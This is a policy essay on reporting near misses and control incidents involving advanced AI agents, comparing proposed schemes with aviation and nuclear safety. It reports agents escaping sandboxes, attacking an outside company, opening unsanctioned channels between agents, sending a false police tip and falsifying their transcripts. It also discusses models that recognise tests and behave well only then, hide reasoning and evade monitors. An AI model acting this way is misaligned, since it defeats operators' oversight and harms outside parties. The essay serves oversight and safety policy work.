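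On October 16 three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced AI agents, which the government now calls "super intelligence". *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that a control near miss is an event that created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. The agencies ask developers to share both control incidents and near misses with NIST and the National Security Agency.

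Under these definitions, the late-May escapes at OpenAI were probably control incidents, and the message board behind the June alarm was at least a near miss. The agencies' examples of control incidents include exploiting a weakness created by human error, so a misconfigured connection does not exempt the break-ins by Anthropic's models. The definitions do not cover Anthropic's missing biological filters, because no agent did anything uninstructed during those eleven months. They also leave out actions caused by an attacker who manipulates an agent.

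*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the practices NIST published leave organizations exposed when agents harm them. Parnes works for a security vendor, which has an interest in selling those organizations protection.

According to Varona's *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (2026), New York opened its registration portal for developers on November 10, and California published recommendations for further AI safety laws eight days later. Several bills in Congress would require incident reports, but Tam notes in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none has become law. The broadest American definition of a reportable event is therefore in a voluntary document, while the laws that carry fines use a much narrower one.

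### Should near-miss reports be mandatory?

AI companies already had a way to warn one another. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed to share safety information voluntarily. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. According to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards; threats, such as attempts to steal or manipulate models; and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including autonomy. Members may use what they learn only for safety and security.

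The Forum argues that near misses generally belong in voluntary channels and that mandatory reports should cover only precisely defined incidents. A broad mandate could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. If the wording is vague, companies will interpret it differently, making their reports hard to compare. Companies will also share fewer warnings with rivals if doing so could trigger a legal duty to report. The Forum adds that deadlines too short for a proper investigation produce unreliable reports.

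The Forum published these arguments in May 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, and its members are the companies that a mandate would bind. It says that information shared through its own channel led to concrete improvements in the first year. But the agreement was already in force when OpenAI's staff saw agents escape, and Anthropic searched its own tests only after OpenAI's public disclosure in July. Either nobody passed on the earlier sightings or the warning did not prompt Anthropic to search.

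Whether there would be too many reports depends on what counts as a near miss. Anthropic's larger search flagged millions of transcripts and confirmed four serious incidents, so a duty to report every flagged transcript would be useless. A duty to report every confirmed escape from a sandbox would produce far fewer reports. NASA and the NRC already handle large numbers of reports by screening all of them and studying only some in detail.

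The concern about candour is harder to answer. Hoefer points out that an honest report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when they knew it, which is as useful to a prosecutor or a plaintiff as to another engineer. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses in training, testing and internal use, and proposes trying out safe harbours, which would legally protect companies that report early and frankly. Arnold and Llerena would ask for brief reports on a wide range of events and detailed ones only on the most serious, and would let companies anonymize and combine some of the reports. This would reduce the burden, but a company would still want to know what a court could do with its report.

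Voluntary reporting can fail because too few companies take part. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) describes a railroad scheme that was modeled on aviation's and also run by NASA. Only 23 of 800 US railroad companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective.

### Designs from other industries

Three years before the Hugging Face attack, Shrishak (2023), in *How to deal with an AI near-miss*, proposed a voluntary, confidential and non-punitive reporting system for AI, modeled on aviation's. Lists of AI incidents relied on news stories, which appear after people have been harmed, so he argued for giving developers and users incentives to report near misses.

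Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They describe any reporting system by its goal, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how far a danger must have developed to be reportable, whether reporting is mandatory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what happens after a report. The table applies five of these seven choices to three US reporting channels.

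| | New York's RAISE Act | Federal practices of October 2026 | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main goal | Accountability | Learning | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Developers and the public to a state office | Developers to NIST and the National Security Agency | Member companies to one another |
| Type of incident | Serious harm, theft of weights, deception by a model | Uninstructed actions by agents | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities |
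| Stage of danger | Harm, except for some deception | Near misses and incidents, with or without harm | No event necessary |
| Enforcement | Mandatory, with fines | Voluntary | Voluntary |

Wei and Heim found that few reporting systems pursue both learning and accountability, because fines discourage the people with the most useful information from reporting. Several separate systems may therefore work better than one, but having too many makes it difficult to combine the data. Wei and Heim cite at least 45 cybersecurity reporting requirements across 22 US federal agencies, some of them duplicates.

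Aviation's model for learning from near misses probably would not transfer easily to AI. AI developers compete in ways that discourage openness, and they have been reluctant to share technical details. Some aviation programs depend on labor unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Close cooperation between a regulator and the companies it oversees helped aviation, but in AI it could lead to regulatory capture, where the regulator serves the industry's interests.

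Even a willing developer needs to know what to put in a report. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that accident investigators use for human error to identify three types of cause. System factors come from how the developer trained and built the agent. Contextual factors come from its task, tools and information. Cognitive errors are mistakes in how the agent noticed, understood, decided or acted. The paper uses "cognitive" only to classify visible behaviour, without assuming that an agent thinks as a person does.

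In the attack on Hugging Face, the training that made the main model persistent would be a system factor, and the impossible tasks would be a contextual factor. A developer that looked only for an error by the agent would not change the training or the tasks. Anthropic's analysis of its own incidents points to a cognitive error, because some models interpreted signs that a target was real in ways that let them continue.

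### Defining a near miss before one happens

Staff who have just been through an event are poorly placed to decide whether it was serious. Defining serious events beforehand leaves less of that decision to them and makes evasion harder. Wei and Heim cite research on state laws that did not require companies to announce thefts of encrypted data. Companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumers filed about 13% fewer complaints about data breaches.

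"Significant" and "reasonably foreseeable" in the federal definitions still leave much to judgement. Someone at OpenAI could have argued in June that a message board was not significant. A developer could instead list observable triggers, such as an agent that reaches a network outside its sandbox, a channel between agents that no test called for, or a safety filter that stops running. Staff would then not have to agree about the danger before reporting these events, all three of which happened in 2025 or 2026.

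But a list of triggers would contain only known hazards, and the airlines in the 2016 study already learned best from those. Arnold and Llerena suggest adding events that are unexpected or that change what people know about the risks, and giving regulators authority to update the rules. An open category like this brings back some vagueness, but it would still be worth having because nobody would have put visa applications on a list in advance.

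### Searching for near misses

Reporting deadlines do little for incidents that nobody finds. New York's 72-hour deadline begins when a company determines that an incident happened or learns facts that make it reasonable to believe one did. In July, a model that Anthropic was testing sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and the police learned of it in early October, a delay the police criticized. A company that never searched its records might never trigger the deadline.

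Matias and Zhang (2026) observe in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that searches after the attack on Hugging Face uncovered similar incidents at other developers. A new duty to report could discourage such searches, because a company would have to disclose only what it found. Wei and Heim cite work suggesting that firms that fear lawsuits sometimes deliberately keep fewer records. A law could remove the advantage of not looking by requiring companies to search regularly and publish a description of their method.

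A developer should also measure how much its search misses. Suppose staff hide 50 invented incidents among the real transcripts and the search finds 40. Its catch rate is about 80%, so if it also finds four real incidents, there are probably about five in total. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the invented incidents resemble real ones, but it is more useful than repeating the same search. A related precaution in the federal practices is to test the monitors with both people and AI systems trying to evade them.

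Developers can search only the records they have kept. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping the inputs and outputs of every component, the model's written reasoning, the exact version of the system and a log of changes to it. They describe Anthropic's 2025 policy of deleting customers' inputs and outputs after 30 days by default, with exceptions. If a 30-day rule had applied to test records, the transcripts of Anthropic's January incident would have been deleted months before August, when staff found them. Longer storage is easier to justify for internal tests, which contain little private information, than for customers' conversations.

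### Scoring what could have happened

AI developers have no equivalent of the NRC's probability of core damage, but they can replay an event, as Anthropic did. Suppose agents escape a sandbox, but their run ends before they do any damage. In replays, they go on to attack an outside company 70% of the time. If staff fail to stop such an attack in half of cases, and the target's defences fail in 20%, the escape had a 7% chance (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.2) of leading to a successful attack, even though a log of outcomes would record no harm.

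The first of these numbers would come from evidence, but the others would be guesses until developers tested how often their staff notice and stop an attack. OpenAI's staff noticed nothing during the real attack. Even a rough score would help an organization rank its near misses, and to calculate it, staff would have to write down which barriers they were counting on.

Replays without an attack can also reassure too much. If a model attacks 3% of the time, there is about a 5% chance that 100 replays will show no attack. A 3% attack rate could matter a great deal to a developer that runs tens of thousands of agents. Replays also require the original model and environment. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the federal practices advise preserving both for investigators.

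### Who receives reports, and what protects the reporter

NASA's role in aviation worked because it could not punish anyone. Wei and Heim give another reason to use a separate body, which is that regulators may avoid collecting incident reports that reflect badly on their own work. New York's office, part of the state's financial regulator, can fine the companies that report to it, so it is better suited to enforcement than to confidential learning. NIST has no such power over developers and would be a more natural counterpart to NASA, though that may change if the White House process turns voluntary reports into evidence against companies.

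New York exempts incident reports from its public records law, which should make companies somewhat franker but also prevents outsiders from learning from the reports. INPO's secret grades have the same problem. Arnold and Llerena worry that useful information will stay in a state agency with little authority to act on it. A public summary without the sensitive details would help other developers and reveal less than a full report.

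Protection for people who report near misses also has to work differently in AI. NASA's system protects a pilot who made a mistake that perhaps nobody else noticed. In an AI test, the agent takes the harmful action, and its logs usually record it. Those with something to lose from a report are the engineer who misconfigured a sandbox, the staff who dismissed an alarm, and the company.

California's law includes whistleblower protections for employees, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. The longer version of Wei and Heim (2025) warns that fear of reprisal can persist even when reports are anonymous. If a small team ran the only test of its kind, its members could hardly report the result anonymously, so employees may need a channel outside the company.

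Regulators could adapt the aviation waiver for companies. They could agree not to fine a developer for a near miss that it reports within a set time, while still penalizing harm to outsiders and repeated failures. Those penalties would preserve some incentive to prevent near misses, as the limits of the aviation scheme do. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from legal discovery.

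### Sharing with rivals

Developers have some reason to help one another. If one company's agents caused a disaster, governments might restrict all of them. American utilities had a similar fear after Three Mile Island. Developers also run similar tests, so one company's mistake can alert others, and Anthropic's search shows that a rival's disclosure can prompt action within days. But a developer that pauses gives its competitors more of a chance to catch up than an American nuclear plant does when it closes for repairs.

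Wei and Heim note that information about safety hazards is critical to learning, but details of a security weakness can help attackers. An agent's escape involves both kinds of information. Developers could quickly describe how a failure arose, for example from impossible tasks combined with a shared network service, and withhold the exact flaw until the software's maker has fixed it. They would not need to disclose how capable the model was or how they trained it, the details they have most reason to protect.

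### Authority to stop

Under the federal practices, developers should start or resume training, tests or releases only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The agencies also recommend policies for shutting systems down when unexpected activity occurs or monitors fail. Before restarting agents, operators should check that containment, logging and shutdown mechanisms work. Checks like these might have delayed OpenAI's July 7 restart, which followed a fix for one route out of the sandbox.

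Leaders who approve a restart also have a schedule to protect, as shuttle managers did. A safety officer who can stop a test without their approval would be more independent, and outside auditors could review each decision to continue. Like regulators, these auditors could judge the officer's decisions only if the company also recorded the warnings it did not act on.

Some bills in Congress would provide ways to suspend dangerous AI systems, but no federal law does so yet. Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* proposes a federal council in which developers and security officials would meet weekly to examine incidents and near misses and reach decisions before the evidence is complete. Regular meetings would at least make it harder for warnings to go unanswered, as the controllers' warnings about Route 4 did. The council would achieve less if it could only advise.

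### Where the comparison with aviation and nuclear power fails

An airline may fly the same type of aircraft for decades, but an AI developer may replace its main model within months. Suppose a sandbox contains one model in all 300 tests. The true escape rate is then unlikely to be above 1%, because at that rate the sandbox would contain the model in all 300 tests only about 5% of the time. If the next model is ten times better at finding gaps, its escape rate could be 10%, which would give it a 65% chance of escaping at least once in its first ten tests.

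A developer can learn more about its next model from a safeguard that failed than from one that held. A sandbox that a weaker model has escaped will probably not contain a stronger one unless the developer repairs it, and even a sandbox that held the weaker model may fail. The inclination to escape, however, may not carry over to the next model, because training can reduce it. In Anthropic's recreated incidents, two newer models did severe harm less often than Mythos 5. A developer should therefore keep separate records of what its models can do and what they tend to do.

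NASA can compare near-miss reports from many airlines, but there are few frontier AI developers, and a government that receives reports from five or six of them will see few independent events. Thousands of agents running in one test may not provide thousands of independent observations, because they may be copies of the same model in the same environment. Competition also gives each company a reason not to share its experience.

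Outside these companies, by contrast, there are too many operators and no central record. Matias and Zhang point to agents that people download and run themselves, and to a demonstration in which researchers used publicly available models to power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Reporting laws for frontier developers may never cover such cases.

A capable model may also behave differently when there are signs that it is being observed. Suppose that a harmful model misbehaves in half of the tests it takes to be real, but recognizes 90% of tests and behaves well in those. It will pass 95% of tests. If the model initially seemed equally likely to be harmful or harmless, ten passes would lower the probability that it is harmful only to about 37%. If it never recognized a test, ten passes would lower that probability to about 0.1%.

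These numbers are invented, and Anthropic says that the agents in its incidents did not try to hide what they did. But it also found that Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, so models' written reasoning can include judgements about whether a situation is real. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalizing a model for reasoning about cheating led it to hide the behaviour. A developer that trains a model not to trigger its monitors could therefore lose its best source of near misses. Airline crews may also fly more carefully with an inspector on board, but they cannot change the flight recorder, whereas agents at OpenAI falsified parts of their transcripts.

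### Would a gradual rise in danger give enough warning?

Some people expect AI to become dangerous gradually, with a long period in which systems can do serious damage but cannot yet cause an irrecoverable disaster. A gradual rise would give developers more close calls to learn from before then. How much this helps depends on how many close calls occur and how often people interpret them correctly.

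A simple model separates the two. Let r be the average number of near misses for each irrecoverable failure, and let q be the chance that a near miss leads people to correct the problem for good. The probability that the failure comes before the correction is then

1 / (1 + r × q)

| | Each near miss leads to a correction 10% of the time | 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 near misses per irrecoverable failure | 83% | 50% |
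| 20 near misses per irrecoverable failure | 33% | 9% |

Even with 20 near misses per failure, an industry that nearly always reads them as reassurance has a one in three chance of disaster. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one correction solves the problem permanently and that the number of near misses per failure stays the same as AI models improve. If stronger models produced fewer near misses per failure, the chance of disaster would be higher.

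Sceptics reject the more basic assumption that early failures teach people how to control much more capable systems. *Will there be warning shots?*, an August 2025 companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that an AI far more capable than humans would not make a clumsy takeover attempt that people could stop. Any warning would come from a weaker system, and companies could blame it on misuse or claim that a smarter model would fix the problem.

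The essay also argues that people take warnings less seriously as they are repeated. Most people were unconcerned when models misbehaved in laboratory tests, and a slightly more determined attempt would no longer be news. NASA could learn from the Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts in 1967, because its engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to find the probable causes. AI developers, the essay argues, cannot trace a model's behaviour in this way, so they train the model until the behaviour becomes rare. The essay's other example is the COVID pandemic, after which governments did not ban the riskiest research on viruses, even though scientists still disputed whether the virus had come from a laboratory.

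People may also respond to a warning by taking more risk. *warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay from before the Hugging Face attack, uses Sputnik as its main example. The Soviet satellite's launch in 1957 frightened Americans, and the US government responded by speeding up its work in science and technology. The essay raises the concern that an AI scare could likewise strengthen those who want to move faster, in this case to beat China.

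The events of 2026 answer some of these objections. OpenAI halted training at considerable cost, and Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts. Anthropic's experiments with restarted models came closer to investigating causes than the sceptics had expected. They showed which evidence changed a model's behaviour, but not what happened inside the model. The federal agencies published a definition of a control near miss about three months after the attack.

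But sceptics can point out that the warnings in May and June, when nobody outside OpenAI had been harmed, did not stop its tests. The largest changes came only after a company announced a break-in.

Anthropic's October disclosures are better evidence that developers can respond to small events. The State Department processed none of the 20 visa applications and said that its systems had not been compromised, but Anthropic itself reported the applications to the government. By then, though, it had faced scrutiny over the summer, and the first application dated from May.
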